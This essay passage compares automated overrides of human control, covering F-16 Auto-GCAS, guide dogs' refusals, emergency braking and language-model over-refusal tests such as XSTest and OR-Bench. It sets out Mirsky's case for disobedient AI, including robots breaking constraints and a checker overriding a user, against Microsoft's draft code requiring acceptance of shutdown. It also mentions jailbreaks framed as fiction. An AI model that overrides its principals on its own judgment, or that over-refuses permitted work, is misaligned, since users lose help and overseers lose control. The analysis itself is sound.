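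The pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because it had been reliable in testing, because of the chevrons, and because it recovered with the same wings-level pull that pilots learn for escaping the ground. These findings support the designers' decision to put avoiding interference ahead of preventing collisions. But the test pilots had far more experience of the system than ordinary pilots would, and the study did not compare it with a version that intervened earlier. Some of the researchers also worked on collision avoidance or on testing Auto-GCAS, so they were not independent.

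Niedober and colleagues put similar questions to 15 engineers from the programme and interviewed 12 of them. When asked how much automation they would accept for Auto-GCAS on a ten-level scale, 80 per cent chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. In the companion study of test pilots, 65 per cent chose the same level. The engineers also plotted their trust against the system's capability. Their trust grew with testing but ended, on average, slightly below the line for calibrated trust. The engineers described this as healthy scepticism and linked it to their responsibility for the pilots' lives.

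Operational pilots are a better test because they did not help develop the system. An online survey of 142 Air Force fighter pilots found that their trust was related to human factors, what they had learned about the technology and the situation. Only about 17 of them (12 per cent) had experienced an activation, so most of the others must have based their opinions on training, colleagues' stories or flights when nothing happened. A survey of this kind can show which attitudes are correlated, but not which of them produce trust.

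In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) conducted semi-structured interviews with F-16 pilots after the system entered service. They found that in the first year pilots generally received it well and trusted it appropriately. Reports of lives saved strengthened that trust. Pilots also tended to blame faults on hardware, which may have protected their confidence in the system's decisions. That is sensible if the hardware was at fault, but otherwise the habit would hide a flaw in the rule for intervening.

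### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's latest available count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer's figure is newer. Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said that Auto-GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026), which reported that Israel would install the system on its F-16s.

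A count of saves leaves out wrong and missed overrides, so it can't be used to calculate Auto-GCAS's precision or the share of crashes it prevents. The often-quoted figure of 98 per cent is an estimate based on past crashes, not a success rate in service. Lyons and colleagues explain that the designers meant the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical incidents.

Even so, individual Auto-GCAS saves are more convincing than a guide dog's refusals, because the dog's handler cannot know whether the driver would have braked. When Auto-GCAS intervenes correctly, less than two seconds remain, and a pilot who has not already begun to recover is unlikely to do so in time. If the pilot is unconscious, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the override. A late trigger therefore makes justified overrides easier to recognise afterwards, provided that the map and sensors were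 right.

### Whether protected pilots take more risks

Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who overtrust Auto-GCAS will believe it can always save them, and will fly more aggressively or use it as a combat tool. The chevrons could encourage this by showing pilots how much closer to the ground they can go. The design assumes that pilots will fly as they did before they had the system. Ho and colleagues' interviews unexpectedly suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations, but interviews do not measure how much lower or faster pilots actually fly.

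If the system really prevented 98 per cent of ground collisions, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many potentially fatal situations for as many of them to die as without it. Extra risk-taking is therefore unlikely to cancel the whole benefit.

The calculation is too optimistic, however, because the 98 per cent comes from crashes by pilots who had no such protection. Pilots who deliberately fly close to the limit may get into situations that the designers never studied. They may also face dangers that Auto-GCAS does not cover, such as collisions between aircraft, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Its engineers have developed a combined system for ground and mid-air collisions, but at the time of its report they lacked a suitable data link for sharing positions between aircraft.

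Riskier flying could also make Auto-GCAS's record look better. If pilots got into more real emergencies, the system would save more of them and a larger share of its activations would be justified, even as more pilots died in the cases it missed. So a rising number of saves is poor evidence that flying has become safer. A better test would compare how close pilots came to the ground on similar missions before and after they got the system.

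### Warning, refusing, blocking and taking control

Auto-GCAS has a narrow trigger and a great deal of authority. Other agents have less authority, and how much an agent has affects what the principal has to do and how much harm a mistake does.

| Authority | Example | What the principal must do | Cost of a mistaken intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A medical program alerts a doctor to a dose that looks wrong | Notice the warning and act on it | Attention, and some willingness to heed the next warning |
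| Refusing | A guide dog stays on the kerb | Wait, investigate or go on without the agent's help | Usually a delay |
| Blocking | A surgical robot halts the surgeon's suturing | Find out why, or remove the block | A delay that may itself be dangerous |
| Taking control | Auto-GCAS pulls the aircraft up | Nothing, until control returns | Danger from the agent's own action |

A warning is not an override, because the principal's action goes ahead unless the principal changes it. A mistaken warning therefore does little harm, but even a correct one can't help someone who is unconscious or has no time to react. Refusing helps only when the agent's cooperation is necessary. A guide dog that refuses to cross, for example, cannot prevent its handler from dropping the harness and walking into the road.

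The threshold for yielding to an override is higher when the override could itself do harm. A needless 5g pull, for example, could injure a pilot or spoil an attack. An agent authorized to take control therefore needs a stricter trigger than one that can only refuse, unless its principal can no longer act at all and so would gain nothing by keeping control.

Overrides also differ in how long they last. Auto-GCAS returns control after a brief manoeuvre, whereas Garmin's Autoland system for light aircraft can fly the aircraft to a runway. AIN's *Emergency Autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) describes Autoland's first use in a real emergency, when a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure and the system engaged automatically. Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They could see why the system had taken over, and they chose to let it land near Denver because of icing, mountains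 and poor visibility. Pilots have time during a flight of that length to decide whether they agree with the override, but not during an Auto-GCAS manoeuvre.

### Mirsky's case for disobedient machines

Mirsky argues that strict obedience limits what an artificial teammate can contribute, particularly where it judges better than the person it works for. She proposes a scale of six levels of autonomy, each with its own form of disobedience.

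| Level | An ordinary agent | How it might disobey |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | A factory arm repeats fixed motions | It cannot, although a breakdown may look like disobedience |
| 1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| 2: occasional autonomy | A robotic vacuum cleaner maps and cleans a room | It refuses to continue when an animal is in its path |
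| 3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot sutures, but calls the surgeon if something unusual happens | It pauses the surgeon's own suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| 4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot works inside a fenced site under supervisors who can redirect it | It crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| 5: full autonomy | A digital agronomist runs a farm | It changes the farm to a type of plant outside its original mission |

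Auto-GCAS fits level 3, at which an agent takes over from a human for a limited time in situations it handles better. Mirsky finds that this kind of disobedience is most common in navigation, where goals are clear, rules are well defined and sensors give reliable data immediately. These conditions are much less present in surgery, education and mental health care. Designers can therefore use a late trigger in fewer settings, because they need to calculate the last moment at which intervention would work, which is possible for an F-16 approaching a ridge but not for a teacher trying to rescue a failing lesson.

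The levels do not rank how hard each override is to justify. The grammar checker is at level 1, yet it overrides a user who has already considered and rejected the correction, when there is no emergency. This example also conflicts with Mirsky's own description of level 1, in which the user decides on each correction. The level 3 surgical robot's override is much easier to justify if the bleeding is real and the surgeon has not noticed it.

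Mirsky acknowledges that people may lose trust in an agent when an override contradicts their intuition, even if it turns out well, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when an override goes wrong. People already manipulate language models by presenting harmful requests as fiction. If a model can set instructions aside, a user might persuade it to set aside its own safeguards too, so Mirsky proposes a second layer of protection around the ability to disobey. Mirsky also wants early research to stay in controlled settings, with clear limits on what the agent may do by itself, and wants human designers to retain ultimate control, including over the thresholds at which an agent acts.

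### Microsoft's case for human control

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published on 14 September 2026 for the company's in-house models, starts from the opposite priority. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft intends the code to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026).

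This still allows a model to disobey some orders. A model that cannot continue within the rules stops and leaves its task unfinished, as a guide dog does when it stays on the kerb. The draft conflicts more directly with Mirsky's level 4, where the warehouse robot breaks a constraint because it judges that an emergency requires doing so.

There are good reasons to prefer that an agent fail at a task rather than work around a rule. A person can usually see that a task is unfinished and change the instructions, while a workaround may stay hidden until it has done damage. A software agent can often wait for an answer, unlike an aircraft 1.5 seconds from the ground. Its emergencies may also be harder to verify. "The deadline is close and the rule is getting in the way" is a much looser trigger than a measured distance from a hillside, and an agent could rationalize acting on it far more often.

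Restricting overrides can do harm when the person in control is wrong. A completely obedient guide dog would step off the platform with a handler who wrongly believed that her train had arrived. An agent permitted to fail a task could refuse such an order, but that permission would not let it act to stop harm that is already under way. Accepting shutdown can also be harmful if stopping halfway is dangerous, as it is for a guide dog team in the middle of a road.

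A late trigger leaves the principal exposed until the last moment. Auto-GCAS can wait because a fighter jet can reliably escape within a second or two. A guide dog that waited until a car was 1.5 seconds away would have little chance of moving its handler, so it has to refuse earlier and accept more wrong refusals. Harms that build up gradually, such as those from a course of the wrong medicine, may become irreversible before anything looks like an emergency.

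Auto-GCAS meets some of the demands of both positions. It acts without waiting for the pilot's approval, as Mirsky recommends for agents that can outperform a human in a particular situation, but people chose its threshold in advance and the pilot can turn it off. The hardest case is a pilot who is awake but disoriented, and who may feel certain that the aircraft is climbing and override a recovery that would have saved both pilot and aircraft. Without the override, though, a pilot who could plainly see open sky ahead could not stop a recovery triggered by a hill that the map showed in error.

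## Testing overrides before relying on them

A principal such as a developer, school or regulator can learn about an agent's overrides before a real emergency by putting the agent through situations where the right response is already known. One test measures how often the agent intervenes when there is danger, and a separate test measures how often it interferes with safe activity.

### Why one test is not enough

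An agent can get full marks for refusing unsafe commands, or for never refusing safe ones, without being able to recognise danger. A guide dog that never leaves the kerb would pass a test made up only of dangers, and one that obeys every command would pass if every road were clear.

Improving one result often worsens the other, as happened with the timing of Auto-GCAS, so a very high score for preventing harm can be a reason to suspect that the agent intervenes too readily. Both tests have to use the same version of the agent and the same settings. Otherwise a developer could measure protection at the most cautious setting and interference at the least cautious one, then report a pair of scores that no single configuration could achieve.

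### Simulated crashes in a light aircraft

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports both tests on a ground collision avoidance system for light aircraft. The team did the work at the University of Tulsa for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Accidents in general aviation, mostly small private aircraft, killed 414 people in the US in 2019. The paper cites an estimate that installing a ground collision avoidance system in every such aircraft could save about 110 lives a year.

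The NASA-designed system continually predicts three escape routes: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It compares each with a terrain map and rules out any that would pass within 50 feet of the ground. When only one route is left and is about to be ruled out, the system calls for that route. Auto-GCAS on the F-16 evaluates only a straight climb, but a light aircraft flies slowly enough for a turn to be a realistic escape.

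To measure protection, the researchers simulated a Cessna 172, a popular light aircraft, over about 2,500 square miles of southern California. The northern half is mostly flat and the southern half mountainous. Each run began with a random position, speed, bank angle, vertical speed and wind. The researchers excluded starting positions that immediately triggered an escape. An autopilot then deliberately flew the aircraft towards the ground. If the collision system triggered an escape, another autopilot flew it. The researchers compared the flight path with a more detailed terrain map and counted a crash wherever the path met the ground.

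Of the 64,493 runs, 49,804 led to an activation, and 771 ended in a crash. The headline protection rate of 98.45 per cent is the share of the 49,804 activations that the aircraft survived. In the remaining runs the aircraft neither triggered the system nor hit the ground within two minutes. The system failed to activate before a crash only once, and the researchers discarded that run because the aircraft had started very close to the terrain.

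Crashes were much more common over the mountains, and many happened near the stall speed, below which the wings cannot generate enough lift. Left-turning escapes failed 3.4 per cent of the time and right-turning ones 1.2 per cent. In a separate test of 645 runs, the system's path predictor was less accurate for left turns, which may explain the difference. In one case with a 30-knot wind, its prediction was off by 200 feet more than the researchers considered acceptable. A pilot flying slowly among mountains should therefore expect the system to be less reliable than it is overall.

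This simulation could not test whether the system leaves safe pilots alone, because it included none. The autopilot flying towards the ground would never have pulled up on its own, so almost any activation would look useful. A system that took control thousands of feet up would probably have scored even higher.

However, most aircraft cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer, which suggests that the system was acting earlier than it had to. Its terrain map may have contributed. To be cautious, the method for compressing the map allows only errors that put the ground too high, and in this area the error was typically about 15 feet.

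### Replaying real flights

Hook and colleagues measured interference by feeding recordings of real flights to the collision system moment by moment. The recordings were of Cessna 172s flying around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County. They came from Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), a system through which aircraft transmit their position, altitude and velocity about once a second.

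The researchers sorted each aircraft's messages by time and removed duplicates and incomplete messages. They split the recording wherever more than 30 seconds of data were missing. They then estimated the aircraft's state between the one-second readings and calculated what the broadcasts leave out, such as the bank angle. To check these calculations, they flew six increasingly extreme flights in a simulator, reduced the data to what ADS-B would have recorded, and compared the reconstruction with the true values.

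When a system overrides a pilot, no one sees what would have happened if the pilot had kept control. Testing the system on recorded flights avoids this problem, because the recordings show what happened without an override. If the system would have taken control but the aircraft flew on safely, the override was probably unnecessary, though it might still have been justified if the pilot escaped only by luck.

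The recordings from January to April 2021 gave 8,241 usable segments and 3,377 flight hours. The system would have activated 6,757 times, or about twice per flight hour, with at least one activation in 34 per cent of the segments. The activations were very unevenly spread. The last column of this table is calculated from the published counts.

| Activations in a segment | Share of segments | Share of all activations |
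|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 43.5% |

(Hook and colleagues give 12.5 per cent for the last group, but that is its share of the segments with at least one activation.)

More than two fifths of the activations therefore came from about one segment in 23. The researchers looked at individual flights and found that the worst cases were pilots in training. Many were practising touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft lands or flies low over the runway, climbs away and circles back to repeat this. The system would often have activated as the aircraft descended and lined up with the runway, when an automatic climb or turn could itself endanger the aircraft.

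The designers had anticipated some of this, so the system suppresses activations inside a list of rectangles around known runways. To measure the effect, the researchers replayed the March flights with and without the rectangles. Suppression cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and raised the share of segments with none from 40 to 66 per cent. Most of the remaining activations were near runways but just outside the rectangles.

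Hook and colleagues suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of an airstrip instead. That would probably stop many needless activations, but it would also leave pilots unprotected over a wider area, including during approaches that are too low. A developer who made the change would have to repeat both the protection test and the replay.

Two needless activations an hour would far outnumber the justified ones. Suppose a light aircraft comes within seconds of hitting the ground once every 10,000 flight hours (an invented figure, and probably too high). For each crash it might prevent, the system would interrupt safe flying about 20,000 times. Yielding to it could still make sense at a safe height, where a needless climb does little harm, but close to a runway the override may be more dangerous than the flight it interrupts. The researchers concluded that the system gave strong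 protection but caused too many nuisance activations, and that its developers might have to give up some protection to reduce them.

### What reconstructed flight data can distort

Errors in the recorded data caused some of the replayed activations. In one recording, the altitude twice fell to almost zero within seconds, and each time the system responded to a dive that never happened. Such errors affected fewer than 1 per cent of the runs. Position errors during touch-and-go landings were more common. The recorded position sometimes drifted off the runway and out of the rectangle in which the system suppresses activations, so the system could activate even though the aircraft was where it should have been.

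A calculated value can also be wrong even when the broadcast is accurate. The researchers worked out the bank angle from other calculated values, so errors accumulated, and they smoothed the result to reduce noise. Tight, continuous spirals were the hardest manoeuvres to reconstruct. The calculations also left out the wind, so the researchers had to use speed over the ground in place of speed through the air. Errors like these could add false activations or hide activations that would have happened in a real cockpit. The 34 per cent is therefore an estimate of how often the system would interfere, and it could be too high or too low.

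Replay has another limitation that better data would not remove, because the first override would have changed the rest of the flight. A pilot interrupted on one landing might have switched the system off, gone home or flown the next approach higher. The first activation in each recording is a reasonable prediction, but the later ones are based on flying that would not have happened as recorded.

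The researchers also had to decide which activations were needless. One student pilot practised emergency landings away from recorded runways, and the researchers judged several of the resulting activations to be warranted because the aircraft was descending towards open ground. But the pilot intended to descend there, so an automatic climb during a well-flown practice landing would be a wrong override, however accurately the system measured the ground. A position log doesn't record the pilot's intentions, so someone has to infer them.

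### How guide dog schools test refusals

Guide dog schools stage dangers because they cannot test a dog's judgment on old recordings. In a traffic check, a staff member drives a car across the path of a dog and its handler, and the instructor watches whether the dog stops or refuses to leave the kerb.

Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* describes how, 20 or 30 years before the article, trainers taught dogs to refuse commands by walking them into moving cars and rapping a cane on obstacles to frighten them. Most modern programmes use rewards. The dog first learns to move forward reliably on command. The trainer then gives the command in front of a barrier or a drop and rewards the dog before it takes a step. Narrow gaps and traffic come later.

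This method could in principle teach a dog to expect a reward for refusing. Trainers told the magazine that it has no effect on dogs' willingness to go forward when the way is clear, but they were relying on impressions rather than a count of refusals on clear roads. Their claim also seems hard to reconcile with Pilot Dogs' experience that too much traffic practice makes some dogs balk at kerbs.

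The International Guide Dog Federation's *IGDF Standards 2026* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets the main international requirements. Schools must meet them to gain the federation's accreditation. A dog must stop or refuse to move when a vehicle would cross its path or might hit the team, and must not set off again, even if the handler tells it to, until there is no risk of a collision.

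Other requirements guard against wrong refusals. The dog must respond accurately to commands such as "forward", keep working despite distractions, and return readily to its task after a distraction. Staff must assess each dog's temperament before training begins, and a suitable dog is not nervous or frightened by sounds. This screening removes some of the dogs most likely to refuse out of fear. The standards also forbid persistent begging for food from the handler, which might give the dog a reason to stop.

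Before a school gives a dog to a handler, a qualified mobility instructor must assess its work, partly while blindfolded. The blindfold makes the test more realistic because the dog cannot take its cue from an instructor who has seen a car. Jack Humphrey's instructors at The Seeing Eye followed their dogs off kerbs for the same reason. Hwang and colleagues report that Gaunet and Besse (2019) assessed 23 guide dogs with blindfolded trainers on four navigation tasks. But a blindfolded instructor still has years of training and knows that a test is under way, so the dog may perform differently with a new handler.

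The school must therefore also evaluate the handler and dog together at the end of their training, which must last at least ten days. The federation recommends, but does not require, that someone other than the team's trainers also take part in certifying it. An outside assessor would have less reason to overlook a weakness and would not know which streets the team had practised on.

The seven standards describe what a competent dog does, but they set no minimum number of traffic checks, no required share of correct refusals and no limit on wrong ones. A handler who learns that a dog has passed cannot tell whether it refused correctly nine times out of ten or 99 times out of 100.

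Even a perfect result would leave the dog's failure rate quite uncertain. A dog that truly fails 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 20 staged encounters without a mistake. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, a school would need about 300 consecutive successes. No school could stage that many encounters without teaching the dog to recognise them as staged. The certificate is better evidence that the dog understands the task than of how often it will fail.

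### Testing cars for needless braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. It overrides a driver who is holding a steady speed or pressing the accelerator. A wrong override can be dangerous because the driver behind has no reason to expect the car in front to brake when the road ahead is clear.

In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. The standard, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires all new light vehicles to have collision warnings and automatic braking that responds to vehicles and pedestrians. Most of its tests present dangers, such as a slower car ahead or a pedestrian crossing the road, at increasing speeds.

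The Department of Transportation included two tests for false activation when it proposed the standard in 2023. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, a metal sheet used to cover roadworks. The plate is safe to drive over, but it reflects radar strongly and can look like an obstacle. In the other, the car passes between two parked vehicles. The car fails if the system adds braking of 0.25g or more, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, to any braking by the driver.

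A car that passes both tests can handle two well-known sources of error, but the tests do not measure how often it will brake for a shadow, a bridge or a vehicle in the next lane. A tester would need about 300,000 miles of ordinary driving without any needless braking to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the car brakes needlessly less than once in 100,000 miles. Replaying sensor recordings from cars already on the road through the braking software could supply those miles more cheaply.

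NHTSA has also investigated unexpected braking in cars on the road. In February 2022 it opened an inquiry into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints, and another into Honda models, which it widened in 2024 to nearly 3 million cars. Complaints can reveal situations that a test track lacks, but they can't show how often cars brake needlessly, because many drivers never report it.

The standard is not yet in force for carmakers. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how litigation and a regulatory freeze left companies unsure when it would apply and in what form. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that cars did not consistently avoid contact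 at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it still considers the question of interference open.

The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and said it would put road users at further risk (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Drivers will encounter automatic braking whatever happens to the standard, because 20 manufacturers have now fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The dispute is over how well the brakes must work. A stricter requirement for stopping at 90 miles an hour could easily cause more needless braking unless regulators test for that too.

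### Test sets for language models

A language model overrides its user when it refuses a request. Developers train models to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm, but a model can learn to react to alarming words instead of the request itself. It may then refuse to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues created XSTest in 2023 to measure this. It contains 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones that it should usually refuse. The safe prompts are of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, questions about historical events and requests for definitions. Many of the unsafe prompts use nearly the same wording as a safe one but ask for something harmful. A model that relies on vocabulary will treat these similar prompts alike, so it cannot do well on both the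 safe and unsafe sets.

The researchers sorted the answers into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2, with the company's original system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22 per cent. A Mistral model without safety instructions answered nearly all the safe prompts but also complied with many of the unsafe ones. Testing with only safe or only unsafe prompts would have missed one model's main weakness.

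OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues presented in 2025, is harder to pass by memorising examples than earlier tests were. It contains 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including about 1,000 especially difficult cases, and 600 harmful prompts as a check. The researchers tested 32 models and found that those that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. Much of what looked like better judgment was therefore a greater readiness to refuse.

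Developers have since reported much lower rates. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported that the model refused well under 1 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. This figure cannot be compared directly with Llama 2's 38 per cent, because Anthropic wrote its own test and XSTest is made up of prompts chosen because they are likely to confuse a model. A low rate on one set of harmless requests may also mean that the set has become too easy.

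Scoring has also become harder. In 2025 OpenAI began training GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. A model that leaves out one dangerous detail and answers the rest may serve the user well, or it may leave out the only part they needed. A test that checks only for refusal phrases will miss this kind of override.

### Why test results may not carry over

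Staged dangers tend to be simpler than real ones, so an agent may do worse outside the test than in it. An autopilot flew the simulated Cessna into the ground, whereas a frightened pilot might pull hard against the recovery. In a traffic check, the driver is ready to brake, and the dog may learn to recognise the school's vehicle or the street used for the checks. In a language-model test, the purpose of a harmful prompt is usually explicit, but a person with bad intentions can hide it or spread the request over a long conversation.

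Harmless cases can mislead in the opposite direction. Test writers look for cases that will trip the agent up, such as a steel plate or a question about killing a process, so the agent may interfere less often in ordinary use. Results also depend on settings that the principal may not know about. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38 to 14 per cent.

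A principal should be especially wary of precision figures from tests. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of unsafe requests and 5 per cent of safe ones, the same rates as the guide dog in the earlier example. Its precision would be about 94 per cent on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, but only 1.9 per cent, like the dog's, if one request in 1,000 were unsafe. The difference comes entirely from the share of unsafe prompts, which the testers chose. The two refusal rates carry over to real use better than precision does, and the principal can combine them with an estimate of how often danger occurs in their own work.

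Even those rates need to come from a setting like the principal's own. The replay around Van Nuys included many students practising landings, so it would overstate how often the system would interrupt a pilot who mostly flies long distances between airports, and might understate it for one who uses unrecorded airstrips. Either pilot would learn more by replaying their own past flights through the system. Guide dog schools address the same problem through training. The International Guide Dog Federation requires them to teach each team to work safely in its own traffic and travel conditions, and to focus the last stage of a dog's training on what its future handler will need.

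## How blind handlers learn to trust a guide dog's refusals

No certificate gives a guide dog's error rate, so a new handler has to judge the dog's refusals by working with it. Before they meet, the handler has only the school's description of the dog. During joint training, an instructor who can see the road explains many of the dog's stops. After that, the handler is usually alone with the dog and has to work out why it stops without help.

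Researchers have studied these partnerships mainly by interviewing handlers and walking with them. None of the studies described here counted a dog's refusals and checked how many were right. The studies therefore show how handlers come to trust a dog and what damages that trust, but not how often the trust is justified.

### Choosing a dog

Schools match dogs to handlers largely on practical grounds. Hwang and colleagues list the handler's age, height, weight, cause of blindness, home area, daily routine and walking speed, along with how hard the dog pulls. The list doesn't include how well the dog judges traffic. The school has already decided that the dog does this well enough, and the handler has to accept the school's decision.

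Walking speed affects how easily a handler can read the dog. Lloyd, Budge and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching*, asked 50 people about 118 partnerships. A few had returned dogs that walked at the wrong speed. These handlers found an inconsistent pace confusing because they might not know why the dog had slowed. If a dog normally keeps a steady pace, its handler can notice when it slows for something.

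The handler can also ask about the dog's past. Of the 50 people, 17 had worked with a dog that had previously guided someone else. Most were content with the idea, some only if they knew the dog's history. Handlers were angry to discover that a previous handler had returned the dog for a problem the school had not mentioned. A handler who knows that a dog is easily distracted by other dogs has a likely explanation when it stops near a barking one. But a dog that one handler complained about may still work well with another, as 15 of 20 returned dogs eventually did.

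A good report from a trainer isn't conclusive either. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 British guide dog owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day* and compared their answers with the trainers' notes on each dog. Trainers could sometimes manage behaviour that a less experienced owner could not, so their assessments missed problems that appeared later. The researchers recommend that schools also consider whether an ordinary owner could get the same behaviour from the dog.

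### Training with an instructor

*Follow the Dog* (Pietrowiak, 2024) describes joint training in Poland and Slovakia in detail, based on 109 interviews and about 780 hours of observation, including about 360 hours accompanying people and dogs on walks and journeys. Handing a dog over to a new handler takes about 80 lesson-hours, sometimes spread over two or three weeks. The lessons begin in the school's city and finish where the handler lives.

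For the first day or two, the instructor walks on the dog's side and holds an extra leash in case the dog fails to stop where it should, so the handler can learn about a missed override without getting hurt. When the pair seem ready, the instructor removes the leash and walks farther away, where the dog cannot easily look round for its old trainer.

Instructors repeatedly tell handlers to follow the dog. One explained that the dog should move first, then the harness handle, then the handler's hand, then the handler. A handler who keeps to this order feels a refusal immediately because the handle stays still, while one who steps out first may be in the road before noticing it.

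Handlers also learn that they can cause a stop themselves. One instructor told a handler that the dog would not move because the handler was pushing on the harness. Another handler was walking so far forward that the dog had no room to turn. Inderscience (2025), summarising research by Warda, describes handler and dog as communicating emotion to each other through the harness. A nervous handler might therefore unsettle the dog and then mistake its hesitation for a warning about the road. Handlers need to consider how they are using the harness before they look for a hazard.

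The instructors did not want handlers to defer to the dog about everything. When one dog indicated that it had reached a pedestrian crossing, the instructor told the handler to make sure by feeling for the raised bumps in the paving, though a handler cannot confirm by touch that a car was coming.

For this reason, the instructor's commentary is especially valuable. Instructors describe the surroundings and the dog's behaviour, and teach handlers to recognise that behaviour through the leash and harness. In one lesson, the instructor asked what might be affecting the dog, and the handler correctly suggested the interesting smells of a lawn. In another, the instructor warned that a small dog was ahead and that the guide dog had stopped concentrating, and told the handler to stop and say the guide dog's name to regain its attention.

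In these lessons, the handler feels what the dog does and learns from a sighted person what was in front of it. But the instructor may guess wrongly about why the dog reacted, and a few weeks of lessons may include very few refusals in front of a real car. The dog is also still adjusting to the handler. Pietrowiak watched dogs gradually stop looking back at the trainer and begin responding to the new handler without waiting for the trainer's confirmation. A dog's behavior in the first lessons may therefore not predict its later behavior well.

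### Giving up control

Trusting the dog can be hard even for someone who knows dogs well. Huopalainen and Satama (2026), in *He gives me everything all the time*, studied 13 assistance dog teams through observation, interviews and photographs. One participant had trained assistance dogs for 20 years while sighted and was used to having them follow commands. According to Optometry Times' *Research highlights guide dogs’ decision-making in supporting visually-impaired handlers* (2026), this person lost their sight, received a guide dog and had to give up that control. A sighted trainer can see why a dog has stopped, so training dogs had not required the same trust.

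Popular Science's *Robots can't replace guide dogs* reports that several other participants, who had never owned a dog, gradually learned to rely on a guide dog and to defer to it in certain situations. Huopalainen and Satama's study describes this experience in detail but was not designed to test whether the participants deferred in the right situations.

Hwang and colleagues interviewed an 81-year-old man who suddenly came to trust his guide dog while training with an instructor in a busy area with construction work. He expected the walk back through the crowd to take hours, but then realised that the dog was getting him past all the people and obstacles. His instructors had always told him to trust his dog, and at that moment he believed it completely.

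He had good evidence for part of that belief. In a crowd a dog makes many decisions within a few minutes, and the handler can check most of them, because a mistake means bumping into someone. But these decisions were about steering, and he learned much less from the walk about whether the dog would refuse to step in front of a car, or how often it would refuse for no reason.

### The first weeks together

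A 77-year-old woman in the same study had worked with guide dogs for 34 years and was on her seventh. After nine days with the new dog, she still found it unpredictable. She said she would trust her life to a guide dog she had worked with longer, but not yet to this one. Her experience had taught her how to work with guide dogs in general, but she still had to get to know this one. She planned to talk to it more than usual so that it would learn to pick out her voice.

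Her caution makes sense given how little a handler can observe in nine days. The dog will have stopped at many kerbs, and she can check each stop with her foot, but it may not yet have refused a single command because of traffic. Three other handlers told Hwang and colleagues that their trust grew as the dog helped them do things they could not have managed alone, such as avoiding obstacles. This too is mostly evidence about the dog's everyday guiding.

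A handler should give more weight to how a dog behaves at work than to how it behaves at home. Nearly all the owners in Craigon and colleagues' study said that their dogs behaved differently in harness and out of it, so a dog that panics at the vacuum cleaner may be calm beside a lorry. Behaviour at home may still offer some clues, because Lloyd and colleagues suggest that a single underlying problem, such as anxiety, could make a dog walk too fast, react too strongly and behave badly indoors.

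Handlers sometimes get sighted help again after the handover. The teams that Pietrowiak followed had check-up meetings 6 and 12 months after it. A handler whose dog keeps stopping at a particular corner could ask the instructor to watch it there.

### Feeling for the cause of a stop

When a dog stops without an obvious reason, the handler can search for one by touch. Hwang and colleagues explain that a handler normally walks beside the dog's hindquarters, holding the harness in the left hand. When the dog halts, the handler can take one more step to stand level with its shoulders, then reach forward with the free right hand or feel for a step or an edge with a foot. Two of the handlers described exploring this way.

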